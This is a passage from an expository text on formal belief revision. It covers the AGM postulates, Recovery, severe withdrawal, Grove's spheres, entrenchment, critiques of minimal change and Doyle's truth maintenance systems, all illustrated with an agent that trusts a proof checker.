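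The checker's agent can make the same mistake. Suppose it comes to doubt both a and b, and gives up the claim that at least one of them is true. By Recovery, it keeps (a∨b)→a, which implies b→a. If it later proves b by hand, it will believe a again, although the proof has nothing to do with a. Niederée, a critic whom Fermé discusses, showed that for any belief p and any sentence q, an agent that gives up p∨q and then learns q gets p back.

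#### Trust in the checker

Suppose the agent makes the deep correction, giving up s as well as a. Because K contained s, Recovery requires the agent to keep a→s, the belief that if a is true, the checker is sound. Someone then proves a without using the checker. The agent derives s from a and a→s, so it trusts the checker again. It also gets back b and c.

Restoring this trust may be reasonable if the agent doubted the checker only because a seemed false, since that reason is now gone. But a→s is equivalent to ¬s→¬a. If the agent receives a report that the checker is unsound instead of a proof of a, it must therefore conclude that a is false, even though an unsound checker can also pass true results. The agent never had any evidence for ¬s→¬a, which was in K only because s was.

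If the agent makes the deep correction on its base instead, it is left with {s→a, s→b, s→c, d}. Adding a gives

{s→a, s→b, s→c, d, a}.

This set does not imply s, because all five sentences can be true when the checker is unsound. The agent believes a because of the new proof and still has no opinion about the checker, b or c. If it is told that the checker is unsound, it does not conclude that a is false. Recovery therefore fails on the base for the deep correction but holds for the local one, where the agent never gave up s and adding a restores everything it had lost.

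The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adapts a similar case from Levi. An agent believes that someone tossed a coin (c) and that it landed heads (h), where h implies c. To work out whether the coin would have landed heads if someone had tossed it, the agent removes c from its beliefs and then adds it back. If it applies partial meet contraction to its belief set, h returns with c and the answer is yes. If its base contains c and h as separate sentences, removing c also removes h, and adding c again does not restore h. The agent then correctly has no view on how the coin would have landed.

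A drawback of the base version is that the agent does not automatically regain its trust in the checker if the doubt about a was a false alarm. It needs new evidence that the checker is sound, or a record that it dropped s only because a seemed false.

### The case for Recovery

Anyone who rejects Recovery needs another way to prevent needless losses. One natural suggestion is that an agent should give up a belief only if that belief helps to imply p. Hansson stated it as the postulate of Core-retainment:

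If q ∈ K and q ∉ K÷p, then there is a belief set K′ ⊆ K such that p ∉ K′ but p ∈ K′+q.

This looks weaker and more plausible than Recovery, and it does not mention adding p back. But every contraction of a belief set that satisfies Core-retainment also satisfies Recovery. The reason is that a conditional p→q can never help to derive p:

1. Suppose the agent gives up p→q, where q is one of its old beliefs.
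2. By Core-retainment, there is a belief set K′ that does not contain p but would contain it after the addition of p→q.
3. So K′ contains (p→q)→p.
4. In classical logic, (p→q)→p is equivalent to p. So K′ contains p, which contradicts step 2.

The agent must therefore keep p→q for every old belief q, which is what Recovery requires. In the example, a→s does not help derive a, so the agent cannot give it up under Core-retainment.

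*Iterated revision and the axiom of recovery* uses this result to defend the intuition behind Recovery. It grants that the counterexamples have some force, but argues that anyone who takes minimal change seriously needs some postulate like Recovery, even if the original is too permissive. *Paraconsistent Belief Revision* (2024) finds that Recovery still follows from Relevance, as it does for classical belief sets, in a logic where a contradiction does not imply every sentence.

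The proof shows that Recovery follows once the agent treats every sentence in its belief set as worth protecting. Core-retainment protects the conditional a→s because it is in K, but Relevance does not protect it on the base B, which doesn't contain it.

Makinson defended Recovery on different grounds. He noticed that the counterexamples all rely on the agent believing one thing only because it believes another, as the reader believed in Cleopatra's son and daughter only because of the book. A belief set does not record such reasons, and Makinson argued that Recovery is acceptable for a "naked" theory, one that comes without them. Hansson replied that actual human beliefs always come with reasons, so we have no reliable intuitions about naked theories that could either confirm Recovery or refute it.

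Hansson's reply is convincing for an agent that has to decide how far a correction should spread. The agent needs to know which beliefs it held only because of the one it is giving up, and a naked theory leaves this out. Fuhrmann made this idea a requirement, called the filtering condition. If an agent removes a sentence from its base to stop deriving p, it should not keep any consequences it believed "just because" it believed that sentence. Under this condition, the agent that dropped s would also have to drop a→s.

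Recovery may also be reasonable if contraction is not an actual change of belief. *Characterization of AGM Belief Contraction in Terms of Conditionals* (2023) concedes that the postulate is open to question if contraction is such a change, made in response to some input, but calls it "entirely natural" under its own interpretation, which uses conditional beliefs.

The dispute over Recovery matters less if the agent is about to accept ¬a. Recovery makes the agent keep extra sentences such as a→s, but these all follow from ¬a, so the agent will believe them after accepting ¬a even if it gave them up before. Makinson proved more generally that for every withdrawal, exactly one AGM contraction leads to the same revised beliefs, and that this contraction keeps at least as much as the withdrawal does. Recovery therefore affects what the agent believes while it is undecided about a, and what it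 will believe if it later decides that a is true.

### Severe withdrawal

The best-known attempt to do without Recovery on belief sets is severe withdrawal, which Hans Rott proposed in 1991. It uses the agent's entrenchment ordering. Let p < q mean that the agent is more reluctant to give up q than p, and suppose that p is not a logical truth. The standard AGM rule and Rott's rule then differ only in what they compare p with:

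| Rule | After giving up p, the agent keeps an old belief q if and only if |
|---|---|
| Standard entrenchment-based contraction | p < (p∨q) |
| Severe withdrawal | p < q |

It is hard to see why the agent should compare p with p∨q, and Fermé reports that Gärdenfors admitted the comparison is "somewhat counterintuitive". The comparison guarantees Recovery. For example, if p is a and q is the conditional a→s, then p∨q is a∨(a→s), which is a logical truth and so more entrenched than a. The standard rule therefore always keeps a→s.

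Severe withdrawal directly compares the entrenchment of a→s with that of a. Suppose the agent believes a→s only because it believes s, and so ranks a→s and s equally. If s is not entrenched enough to survive, a→s is removed too, so a later proof of a no longer restores trust in the checker.

But severe withdrawal discards every belief that is no more entrenched than the one the agent gives up, even if the two are unrelated. Suppose the agent is most reluctant to give up s. It ranks the three conditionals s→a, s→b and s→c equally in second place, and d last because it only vaguely remembers the library's opening hours. It can derive a only by using s→a, so a is no more entrenched than the conditionals. When it gives up a by severe withdrawal, it keeps s but loses all three conditionals and d. It still trusts the checker but no longer believes any of the results the checker passed.

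Using a base does not help if the agent applies the same rule to it. Mary-Anne Williams defined such an operation for bases and called it brutal contraction. In *Studies on Brutal Contraction and Severe Withdrawal*, Garapa, Fermé and Reis (2016) proved that brutal contraction removes the same base beliefs as the corresponding severe withdrawal, as long as every group of base beliefs has a highest-ranked and a lowest-ranked member. With the ranking above, both leave the agent with only s and its consequences.

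The general form of the problem is a property called Expulsiveness:

If neither p nor q is a logical truth, then p ∉ K÷q or q ∉ K÷p.

Expulsiveness follows from Rott's rule. To keep q when it gives up p, the agent must be more reluctant to give up q than p, and to keep p when it gives up q, the reverse must hold. These conditions cannot both be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a scholar who believes that her car is in front of the house and that Shakespeare wrote *The Tempest*. She should be able to give up either belief and keep the other, but Expulsiveness rules out at least one of these changes.

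Other proposals try to avoid both faults. Lindström and Rabinowicz suggested that a reasonable contraction should keep at least as much as severe withdrawal and no more than the standard rule. Fermé developed semi-contraction, which satisfies Recovery in only some cases. Levi allowed the agent to choose from a wider range of sets than the remainders. Hansson and Olsson proved that his construction covers every withdrawal that changes nothing when the input is a logical truth, including one that forgets everything, so the agent needs some further measure of which losses matter. *Belief Change based on Knowledge Measures* (2024) defines both an AGM contraction, which satisfies Recovery, and a severe withdrawal built from it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in its July 2026 revision, still describes finding a plausible contraction for belief sets that does not satisfy Recovery as an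 open problem.

An agent that has a base can avoid the problem by performing partial meet contraction on the base and taking the consequences afterwards:

K÷p = Cn(B÷p)

If the checker's agent gives up *a* in this way and drops *s*, it also drops *a→s*, and it keeps *d* no matter how weakly it believes *d*.

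## Accepting the correction: revision and the principle of minimal change

Suppose someone has now verified the counterexample, so the agent should accept ¬a as well as stop believing a. The standard definition of revision, the Levi identity, combines two operations that the agent already has:

K*p = (K÷¬p)+p

To revise by ¬a, the agent contracts by ¬¬a, which is equivalent to a, and then adds ¬a and its consequences. It makes all its choices during the contraction, including the choice between the local and the deep correction.

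An agent with a belief base can also take the steps in the reverse order, adding ¬a first and then removing sentences until the base no longer implies a. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this external revision, and calls the usual order internal revision. External revision does not work for closed belief sets, because adding ¬a to a set that contains a would make it contain every sentence.

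### The revision postulates

The AGM theory has six basic postulates for revision, as it does for contraction. An operation satisfies all six if and only if the Levi identity yields it from some partial meet contraction.

| Postulate | Formula | What it requires when the agent learns ¬a |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | K*p = Cn(K*p) | If the agent keeps s and s→b, it keeps b. |
| Success | p ∈ K*p | The agent believes ¬a. |
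| Inclusion | K*p ⊆ K+p | Nothing, because K+¬a contains every sentence. |
| Vacuity | If ¬p ∉ K, then K*p = K+p | Nothing, because K contains a. |
| Consistency | K*p is consistent if p is consistent | The agent gives up s or s→a. |
| Extensionality | If p↔q ∈ Cn(∅), then K*p = K*q | The agent responds in the same way to any equivalent report. |

Vacuity is the only one of the six basic AGM postulates for revision that requires the agent to keep its old beliefs, and it applies only if the new sentence does not contradict them.

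Two supplementary postulates relate revisions by different sentences:

- Superexpansion: K*(p∧q) ⊆ (K*p)+q.
- Subexpansion: if ¬q ∉ K*p, then (K*p)+q ⊆ K*(p∧q).

Together, the two supplementary AGM postulates imply that if q is compatible with what the agent believes after revising by p, then learning p and q in one report has the same effect as revising by p and simply adding q. Suppose the agent would respond to ¬a by giving up s, which would leave it with no view on b. If it learns in one report that a and b are both false, it should end up with the beliefs it would have had after revising by ¬a and then adding ¬b.

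Given the six basic postulates, these two are equivalent to a condition called Disjunctive factoring, which requires K*(p∨q) to be K*p, K*q or their intersection. Suppose the agent learns that at least one of a and b is false, but not which. If it has no reason to suspect one more than the other, it believes only what it would have believed both on learning that a is false and on learning that b is false. If it would have made only a local correction in each case, it still trusts the checker, still believes c, and believes that exactly one of a and b is false.

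### Grove's spheres

In 1988 Adam Grove described revision geometrically, using possible worlds. In a possible world, each sentence of the language is either true or false. If the language contains only s, a, b, c, d and their combinations, there are 32 worlds, and the agent's belief set K is true only in the world where s, a, b, c and d are all true.

Grove surrounds the worlds in which K is true with nested spheres. The further out a world lies, the less plausible the agent considers it. To revise by p, the agent finds the narrowest sphere that contains a world where p is true. It then believes whatever is true in all the worlds in that sphere where p is true. Grove proved that these revision operations are exactly the partial meet revisions based on a transitive ranking, so they satisfy all eight postulates.

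The table gives two ways of arranging the 32 worlds. T stands for true and F for false, and the numbers show how far out each world lies.

| World | s | a | b | c | d | Distance for a local revision | Distance for a deep revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | T | T | T | T | T | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | T | F | T | T | T | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | F | F | T | T | T | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | F | F | T | F | T | 2 | 1 |
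| 5 | F | F | F | T | T | 2 | 1 |
| 6 | F | F | F | F | T | 2 | 1 |
| The other 26 | | | | | | 3 | 3 |

With the first set of distances, the nearest world where a is false is world 2. The agent believes what is true there, so it accepts ¬a and keeps s, b, c and d. With the second set, the nearest such worlds are 3, 4, 5 and 6. In all of them the checker is unsound and the library closes at six. But b and c are each true in some of these worlds and false in others, so the agent suspends judgement on both.

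Under the first arrangement, the agent can still conclude that the checker is unsound. Suppose a single report says that a and b are both false. This rules out world 2, where b is true, and the nearest remaining worlds are 5 and 6, where the checker is unsound. So the same arrangement can produce a local revision when one result is reported false and a deep one when two are.

### Entrenchment

An entrenchment ordering gives the same information as the spheres, but it ranks sentences instead of worlds. One belief is more entrenched than another if the agent would keep the first and give up the second on learning that they are not both true. Gärdenfors proposed that an agent should keep the beliefs that are most useful in inquiry. For instance, it should usually prefer a law of nature to a single factual statement because the law explains more. This standard would favour s over s→a, since s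 supports three results and s→a supports only one. But a belief that supports many results may still be false, and if s is false, keeping it does more harm than keeping s→a would.

Let p ≤ q mean that q is at least as entrenched as p. The ordering must meet five conditions:

- Transitivity: if p ≤ q and q ≤ r, then p ≤ r.
- Dominance: if p implies q, then p ≤ q. The agent cannot give up q without giving up p too.
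- Conjunctiveness: p ≤ (p∧q) or q ≤ (p∧q). With Dominance, this makes a conjunction exactly as entrenched as its less entrenched part.
- Minimality: if K is consistent, the sentences outside K are exactly those that rank lowest.
- Maximality: only logical truths rank highest.

To revise by ¬a, the agent keeps every belief that is more entrenched than a, adds ¬a, and takes the consequences. In general,

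K*p = Cn({q ∈ K : ¬p < q} ∪ {p}).

The ranks follow from the spheres. A sentence is as entrenched as the distance to the nearest world where it is false, so the two arrangements above give these values:

| Sentence | Local revision | Deep revision |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 1 |
| s→a | 1 | 2 |
| s | 2 | 1 |
| b and c | 2 | 1 |
| s→b and s→c | 3 | 3 |
| d | 3 | 3 |

In the local column, s, b, c, d and the conditionals s→b and s→c rank above a, so the agent keeps them and drops s→a. In the deep column, only d and the conditionals s→a, s→b and s→c rank above a, so the agent keeps s→a, combines it with ¬a, and concludes ¬s.

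### Where the principle of minimal change comes from

The idea that a correction should disturb as little as possible is older than the AGM theory. In *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, Quine (1951) argued that we can test our statements about the world against experience only as a group. When a prediction fails, we learn that something in the system is wrong, but not what. We can keep any particular statement if we change enough of the others, and no statement is safe from revision. In the checker example, the counterexample refutes s and s→a together, but neither alone.

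Logic leaves so much open that the agent needs another guide. According to Rott, in *Two Dogmas of Belief Revision*, Quine offered three criteria: the new system should fit the experience and be simple, and the change should disturb the old system as little as possible. The AGM theorists adopted the third, under names such as informational economy.

Quine later considered his original holism needlessly strong. He came to speak of clusters of sentences just large enough to imply something observable, rather than the whole of science. These clusters resemble kernels. The set {s, s→a} is just large enough to imply a, and it doesn't include d, the belief about the library. If only such a cluster is in question when a prediction fails, the agent has no reason to reconsider d. The AGM theory for belief sets doesn't contain this restriction.

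### Amnesic revision

Consider an agent that follows this rule:

- K*p = K+p if ¬p ∉ K
- K*p = Cn({p}) if ¬p ∈ K

As long as new information fits its old beliefs, the agent adds it. When new information contradicts them, the agent keeps only the new sentence and its consequences. Rott calls a revision with this outcome amnesic. Full meet contraction on a belief set, followed by adding ¬a, has the same outcome.

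This rule satisfies all eight postulates. Closure, Success, Consistency and Extensionality clearly hold for Cn({p}). Inclusion holds because K+p contains every sentence if p contradicts K, and Vacuity applies only when there is no contradiction. For the supplementary postulates there are three cases:

1. If p contradicts K, so does p∧q. Then K*(p∧q) = Cn({p∧q}) = (K*p)+q, as both postulates require.
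2. If p∧q is consistent with K, both sides equal K+(p∧q).
3. If p is consistent with K but p∧q is not, then K*p contains ¬q. So (K*p)+q contains every sentence, which satisfies Superexpansion, and the condition of Subexpansion is not met.

In terms of spheres, the agent puts world 1 in the centre and the other 31 at distance 1. It considers all ways of being wrong equally plausible, so after learning ¬a it can rule out only the worlds where a is true.

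The postulates therefore set no limit on the damage a single correction can do. Freund and Lehmann (1994), in *Belief revision and rational inference*, had already observed that the postulates do not seem to require the agent to retain old beliefs when the new sentence contradicts its belief set. They responded by adding a postulate that makes the old beliefs matter even less. If two belief sets both contain ¬p, revising either by p must give the same result. The agent then ignores its old beliefs and adopts p together with whatever it thinks is normally true when p is.

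Freund and Lehmann give an example in favour of this policy. Someone believes that it will rain in Paris and in Orléans, then learns that there are no clouds over Paris. The smallest correction would keep his belief about Orléans. But if he thinks that Orléans is normally dry when the sky over Paris is clear, he should give up both beliefs.

This is a good reason to change more than consistency requires, but it depends on the agent having such a rule of thumb. The checker's agent will still believe d only if it thinks the library normally closes at six when a is false. If the agent treats only the logical consequences of p as normally true, the revision is amnesic. Freund and Lehmann also proved that, for any single belief set, every AGM revision agrees with some revision that obeys their extra postulate. So, using the AGM postulates alone, we can never tell from how an agent revises one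 belief set whether its old beliefs influenced the result.

### Rott's two observations

Rott collects ten published statements of minimal change, two of them from a paper he co-wrote. They express two maxims, to change the old beliefs as little as possible and to give up the least entrenched ones. He calls both maxims dogmas because researchers recited them without following them.

#### No revision is closer than another

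One can compare two revisions of K by listing the sentences on which each differs from K. For a revision K′, this list, written K△K′, contains the old beliefs that K′ lacks and the new beliefs that K lacks. One revision would then be a smaller change than another if its list were a proper subset of the other's.

Rott proved that this never happens when the new sentence p contradicts K. Let K′ and K″ be any two different sets that are consistent, closed and contain p:

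1. Since the sets differ, one of them contains a sentence that the other lacks. Suppose q is in K″ but not in K′.
2. K contains ¬p, so it also contains p→q. K″ contains p→q because it contains q. K′ does not, since p and p→q would give it q. So p→q is on the list for K′ only.
3. K″ contains p∧q. K does not, because it contains ¬p and is consistent, and K′ does not because it lacks q. So p∧q is on the list for K″ only.

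The local revision Cn({¬a, s, b, c, d}) keeps s, which the amnesic revision Cn({¬a}) loses. But the local revision also adds ¬a∧s, which the agent did not believe before and which the amnesic revision does not add. Neither revision's list of changes is therefore part of the other's. By this measure, the amnesic revision, which forgets everything, is no larger a change than the local one, which excuses the checker for one mistake.

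In a belief set, s and ¬a∧s have the same standing. One could reasonably object that ¬a∧s hardly counts as a change, since it only joins an old belief to the new one that the agent had to accept. But the agent would need a belief base to treat s as a belief that matters and ¬a∧s as a mere consequence.

Rott draws two possible conclusions from the maxim. If every revision is minimal, the agent may choose any of them, or it may cautiously keep only what they all share, in which case every correction of a false belief is amnesic.

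#### The more entrenched belief may go

AGM revisions use an entrenchment ordering, which makes the maxim about entrenchment seem safer, but an agent can follow the AGM rule and still remove the more entrenched of two conflicting beliefs.

Rott's example has the same form as the checker's, except that the agent needs another good reason to believe a. Suppose several colleagues have also confirmed it. The agent would be mildly surprised to find the checker unsound, more surprised to find a false, and most surprised to find both. The four kinds of world then lie at these distances:

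| | a is true | a is false |
|---|---|---|
| The checker is sound | 0 | 2 |
| The checker is unsound | 1 | 3 |

Let s mean that the checker is sound, and a that the result is true. The nearest world where s is false is at distance 1. The nearest world where s→a is false, because the checker is sound but the result is false, is at distance 2. So s is less entrenched than s→a. But the checker is sound in the nearest world where a is false, so an agent that learns ¬a keeps s and drops s→a.

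This outcome makes sense. The agent was reluctant to give up s→a mainly because it was confident of a, which implies s→a, and it loses that reason once it accepts that a is false. It also keeps its well-entrenched belief that the checker would be sound even if a were false (¬a→s), so it derives s again from ¬a.

The ranking of s against s→a therefore decides between the two repairs only if a has no other support. If a has other support, the agent may keep s even when s ranks below s→a. If s ranks above s→a, the agent always keeps s. This is because s→a is at least as entrenched as a, so s also ranks above a.

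Rott proved that similar pairs exist in nearly every non-amnesic revision. The only requirement is that the new sentence p is consistent and at least moderately surprising, which means that some old belief x is less entrenched than ¬p. Let y be a sentence that the agent believes after the revision and that does not follow from p alone. The two culprits are (¬p∧x)∨(p∧y) and ¬p∨¬y:

1. Together they imply ¬p, because if p were true, the first would require y and the second would require ¬y.
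2. After the revision the agent believes p and y, so it keeps the first and drops the second.
3. The first is less entrenched. It is false in the nearest world where x is false, which is closer than any world where p is true. The second is false only in worlds where p is true.

If p is ¬a and both x and y are s, the two culprits are equivalent to s and s→a.

Rott concedes in a footnote that someone might find a more global version of the maxim. The observation does not affect the AGM rule, which compares each belief with ¬p, not with the other beliefs involved in the conflict. But it is wrong to describe that rule, as people often do, as giving up the less entrenched of two conflicting beliefs.

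### Four defences of minimal change

Rott considers four ways to rescue the principle.

One could instead measure only the contraction. A contraction adds nothing, so there are no additions to weigh against the losses. If one contraction keeps everything that another keeps and more, it is clearly the smaller change. Rott argues that this comparison does not carry over to revision, even though revision consists of contraction followed by expansion. The agent that kept more in the contraction also derives more new beliefs when it adds p, so its final set need not be closer to K. The Recovery postulate doesn't help either, since it permits contractions that lead to amnesic revisions.

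**Appeal to the representation theorems.** Every operation that satisfies the AGM postulates corresponds to choosing the best options under some ordering, such as the nearest worlds, and this looks like minimising change. Rott has three answers:

- The postulates don't protect old beliefs when p contradicts them, so a theorem that restates the postulates cannot protect them either.
- Calling the selected worlds "nearest" is an interpretation. With the ordering reversed, the same mathematics would describe an agent that chooses the farthest worlds.
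- When several options tie, the agent has to treat them alike and keep only what they share. This rule takes priority over small losses, and if all the options tie, the result is amnesic.

The third answer is the most damaging because it applies even if one accepts the word "nearest". The amnesic agent also selects the nearest worlds where a is false, but all such worlds are equally near in its ordering.

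One proposal is to include the entrenchment ordering in the agent's state, along with its beliefs, and to define a minimal change as one that alters the ordering as little as possible. Craig Boutilier and Rott himself both worked out precise versions, but the proposal gives bad results in repeated revision. Suppose someone believes that Barney is French or Flemish, learns that he is not French, and then learns that he is not Flemish. Under this proposal, she ends up believing that he is French, because she accepted the first report only at the lowest possible rank and gave it up as soon as the second arrived.

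Rott proved that an agent must have an opinion on every question if it revises its beliefs by minimising its loss of true ones. The case for this rule is that there is no point in preserving false beliefs. Suppose the agent believed ¬p and now accepts p, which is true, but its revised set leaves some true sentence q undecided. The agent used to believe p→q, because it believed ¬p. This conditional is true, and the agent has lost it. The agent could have adopted the set of all truths, which also contains p, without losing any true belief, so its revision was not minimal. Rott gives a similar proof for the case where p is false.

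The same reasoning shows that an agent always loses some true beliefs when it corrects an error, unless it learns every truth at once. Suppose it will in fact rain tomorrow, but the agent has no view on this before or after it learns ¬a. While it believed a, it also believed "a is true or it will rain", which is true because it will rain. When it gives up a, it loses this true belief too. The belief is unimportant, but it is included in a count of true sentences.

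Rott argues only that minimal change does not describe how the AGM theories work. He takes no position on whether people should be conservative about their beliefs.

### Counting losses and additions separately

In *Minimal Belief Change and the Pareto Principle*, Schulte (2001) keeps the principle of minimal change but uses decision theory to define it. He treats giving up old beliefs and adopting new ones as two separate things to minimize. A change is Pareto-minimal if no alternative does less of one without doing more of the other.

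Schulte's example is a cognitive scientist who believes that if SOAR, an AI system, is not intelligent, then no machine is. She learns that SOAR is not intelligent. If she keeps the conditional, she gives up no old beliefs but has to adopt the new belief that no machine is intelligent. If she drops the conditional, she gives up an old belief but avoids adopting the new one. Both changes are Pareto-minimal. The AGM postulates allow only the first, because Vacuity requires her to keep everything that the new information does not contradict. Schulte concludes that Vacuity goes beyond minimal change and may instead be a general principle of rationality.

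For belief sets he proved that a revision of K by p is Pareto-minimal if and only if

1. it contains p,
2. it contains nothing that does not follow from K and p together, and
3. it leaves K unchanged if K already contained p.

When p contradicts K, condition 2 rules nothing out, because K and p together imply everything, and condition 3 does not apply. So every belief set that contains p qualifies, including the amnesic one, which agrees with Rott's first observation. Minimising losses first and additions second does not solve the problem, because a consistent agent would then need an opinion on every question, as with maxichoice contraction.

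Belief bases give a much better result. Schulte counts only changes to the base, not to what follows from it, so the agent can avoid additions without extra losses. He proved that the consistent Pareto-minimal revisions of a base are exactly those in which the agent removes just enough sentences to make the rest consistent with p and then adds p. For the checker's base, these are the local repair, which drops only s→a, and the deep repair, which drops only s.

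Dropping both sentences is a larger change than dropping either one, and so is dropping d. The definition therefore rules out amnesia for this base, but it favours neither the local nor the deep repair. Schulte does not count the extra loss of b and c under the deep repair, because they are only consequences of the base.

The protection also depends on how the agent has written its base, because the agent can make small corrections only if it has stored its beliefs in small pieces. Suppose it had stored all five sentences as one conjunction. That conjunction implies a, so the agent would have to remove it and would be left with {¬a}. This revision is both Pareto-minimal and amnesic.

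In *Minimal Belief Change and Pareto-Optimality*, a shorter version of the work, Schulte suggests that the relative weight of losses and additions may depend on the context. An agent has good reason to avoid losing old beliefs that record reliable evidence, but less reason to avoid losing those that are only its current best guesses.

### Describing the setting first

In *Belief Revision: A Critique*, Friedman and Halpern object to how researchers in the field argue for their postulates. Researchers typically list some conditions, defend each in a sentence or two, and prove a representation theorem. Friedman and Halpern think nobody can judge such conditions without knowing the setting, which they call the ontology. The ontology should specify what the agent's state consists of, what the agent can observe, whether its observations are certain, and how it revises its state.

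They test this on two postulates that Rott had once called "beyond controversy", one of which is Success. A scientist who believes that heavy objects fall faster than light ones might drop a five-kilogram textbook and a light novel from the Tower of Pisa and see them land together. She will probably not abandon her belief after one trial. Success is reasonable if the agent revises only by sentences it has already decided to accept, as Gärdenfors assumed, but then the theory of revision does not explain how the agent makes that decision.

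The other postulate states that if a consistent agent already believes p, learning p changes nothing. This follows from Vacuity, but confirmation can make a belief firmer without adding any sentence to the belief set. Suppose the checker's agent has the ordering that leads to a deep revision, and an auditor reports that the checker is sound. The agent already believed s, so its belief set stays the same. Yet it should now be more reluctant to give up s, and if it later learns ¬a, it may reasonably drop s→a instead. The belief set alone therefore cannot determine how the agent should respond to the next error.

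Friedman and Halpern describe two settings. In one, the agent has reliable sensors and knows whatever it observes. Its observations never contradict one another, so it never has to revise by p and later by ¬p. In the other, as in semi-revision, the agent weighs an observation against the beliefs it contradicts and may reject it.

The first setting can also accommodate an unreliable instrument, such as the checker, if the agent separates the instrument's output from what that output indicates. The agent observes that the checker passed a, and infers a. On the strict interpretation of "sound", this observation puts s→a beyond doubt, so the agent has to give up s. On the lenient interpretation, the agent could give up either s or s→a. The description of the setting can therefore settle which sentence to give up when measures of change do not.

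Friedman and Halpern deliberately leave open how detailed such a description must be, and one can always ask for more detail. But their criticism applies to the principle of minimal change. Whether a revision is small depends on what the agent's state contains, and the AGM postulates for belief sets leave out how strongly the agent holds its beliefs and why.

### What survives of the principle

If the new information contradicts none of the agent's beliefs, Vacuity requires the agent to keep them all. If there is a contradiction and the agent has a belief base, it can still keep the sentences that play no part in the conflict. This is the most useful part of the principle. An agent that follows it keeps d, s→b and s→c when it learns ¬a, and does not need a way to measure the distance between belief sets.

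The principle does not determine whether the agent should give up s or s→a. The agent can record a preference between them in an entrenchment ordering, but it needs some other reason for that preference. Gärdenfors's point that information takes effort to acquire gives it one reason to keep s, because giving up s would also mean losing b and c. The strength of this reason depends on how much effort it would take to check b and c again, and on how likely they are to be false.

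## Withdrawing what rested on the error

Suppose the agent accepts ¬a, blames the checker and gives up s. It believed b and c only because the checker had passed them. It loses both if it revises its belief base, but the AGM postulates allow it to keep them if it revises its belief set. *The Cost of Consistency* (Testa 2015) describes the AGM position as allowing a reasoner who gives up one belief to keep another that was justified only by the first, as long as the resulting set is consistent.

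Here the result is consistent, since an unsound checker can pass true results. The agent could reach it through a different arrangement of Grove's spheres. In the arrangement that led to a deep revision, four worlds were tied at distance 1. The checker was unsound and a was false in all four, but b and c were both true in only one. If that world stays at distance 1 and the other three move out to distance 2, the agent responds to ¬a by concluding that the checker is unsound, and it goes on believing b and c. Because this revision comes from a system of spheres, it satisfies all eight postulates.

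This arrangement would make sense for an agent with other evidence for b and c. The checker's agent has none, but its belief set K contains b, c and d without recording that b and c came from the checker and d did not.

### Doyle's justifications

A truth maintenance system keeps the missing record. It runs alongside a reasoning program, which reports each inference it draws. Doyle (1992), in *Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision*, gives a simplified description of the system he built in 1979.

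The system stores nodes and reasons. A node stands for a possible belief and is labelled "in" if the agent currently holds that belief and "out" otherwise. Labelling b "out" does not mean that the agent believes ¬b, which would need its own node. A reason, or justification, has the form (I, O, n), where I and O are lists of nodes. The system labels n "in" whenever every node in I is "in" and every node in O is "out". A reason with an empty O works like an ordinary step in an argument. If O is not empty, the agent holds n as an assumption, which lapses when any node in O becomes "in".

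Let u be the node "the checker is unsound". The checker's agent can then record its beliefs as follows:

- ({}, {u}, s): believe that the checker is sound, unless u is in.
- ({s}, {}, a), ({s}, {}, b) and ({s}, {}, c): believe each result if s is in.
- ({}, {}, d): believe d without further conditions.

The conditionals s→a, s→b and s→c have become reasons, which Doyle's system treats as rules of inference rather than beliefs. The system therefore keeps them whether or not the agent believes s.

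A labelling is legal if it meets two conditions:

1. If a reason applies, the node it supports is in.
2. If a node is in, there is a noncircular argument for it from reasons that apply.

In AGM theory, the counterpart to condition 1 is Closure, which requires the agent to believe whatever follows from its beliefs. The theory has nothing like condition 2, which requires the agent to drop any belief that has lost its support.

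#### Relabelling after a retraction

Suppose an auditor reports that the checker is unsound, and the agent adds the reason ({}, {}, u). The system can update the labels in three steps:

1. It labels u "in". The only reason for s no longer applies, so s goes out.
2. It provisionally labels "out" every node whose argument ran through s, which means a, b and c.
3. It searches for other reasons for these nodes and restores any node that still has an argument.

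In step 3 the system finds nothing, so all three results stay out. The agent never has to decide about b or c separately.

Suppose the agent had also proved b by hand. Let m be the node "the proof by hand is correct", with the reasons ({}, {}, m) and ({m}, {}, b). This time the system restores b in step 3.

| Node | Before the report | After it | After it, with a proof of b by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
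| u | out | in | in |
| s | in | out | out |
| a | in | out | out |
| b | in | out | in |
| c | in | out | out |
| d | in | in | in |

The system needs step 2 because beliefs can support each other in a circle. Suppose the agent knows that b is equivalent to another result, f, and has recorded ({b}, {}, f) and ({f}, {}, b). When s goes out, a system that only checked whether each node still had some reason would keep b because of f, and f because of b. Condition 2 forbids this. The system takes both nodes out and restores them only if one has an argument that starts outside the circle.

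Some collections of reasons allow more than one legal labelling. If the agent should believe x unless it believes y, and y unless it believes x, it can legally believe either one. Doyle designed his system to choose the labelling that differs least from the old one, though for speed it only approximates this. So the system also follows a principle of minimal change, but it compares only states in which every belief has an argument. This excludes keeping b and c after the auditor's report, even though that would be a smaller change.

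#### Dependency-directed backtracking

So far the agent has learned directly that the checker is unsound. If it learns ¬a instead, it has to work out which belief to give up. Doyle's system does this with a separate procedure, dependency-directed backtracking, which traces a contradiction back to the assumptions behind it.

The system does not interpret its nodes, so the reasoning program must declare that a and ¬a conflict by adding a contradiction node, ⊥, with the reason ({a, ¬a}, {}, ⊥). To allow a local correction, the program also needs the assumption r from the discussion of Reiter, that the check of a used the right file. The reason for a then becomes ({s, r}, {}, a), and the reason for r is ({}, {w}, r), where w is "the check of a used the wrong file".

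When ¬a comes in, so does ⊥. The backtracker follows the argument for ⊥ back through a and finds the assumptions s and r. It defeats one of them by supplying a reason for a node on its outlist:

- To defeat r, it adds ({s, ¬a}, {}, w). Then w comes in and r and a go out, but b and c stay in. This is the local correction.
- To defeat s, it adds ({r, ¬a}, {}, u). Then u comes in, and s, a, b and c go out. This is the deep correction.

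The new reason records why the agent made the correction, which can matter later. Suppose the agent defeats r, and an auditor then shows that the checker is unsound. Now s goes out, so the reason for w no longer applies. The agent stops believing that it used the wrong file, because it adopted that belief only to reconcile its trust in the checker with the counterexample. If the agent had simply deleted r, it would have no record of why it did so.

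The backtracker defeats assumptions but never removes premises or reasons. If the agent had entered s as a premise, ({}, {}, s), without r, the backtracker would find no assumption to defeat and would leave ⊥ in. Doyle complains that many discussions wrongly credit his system with keeping beliefs consistent, when it only makes the labels agree with the reasons.

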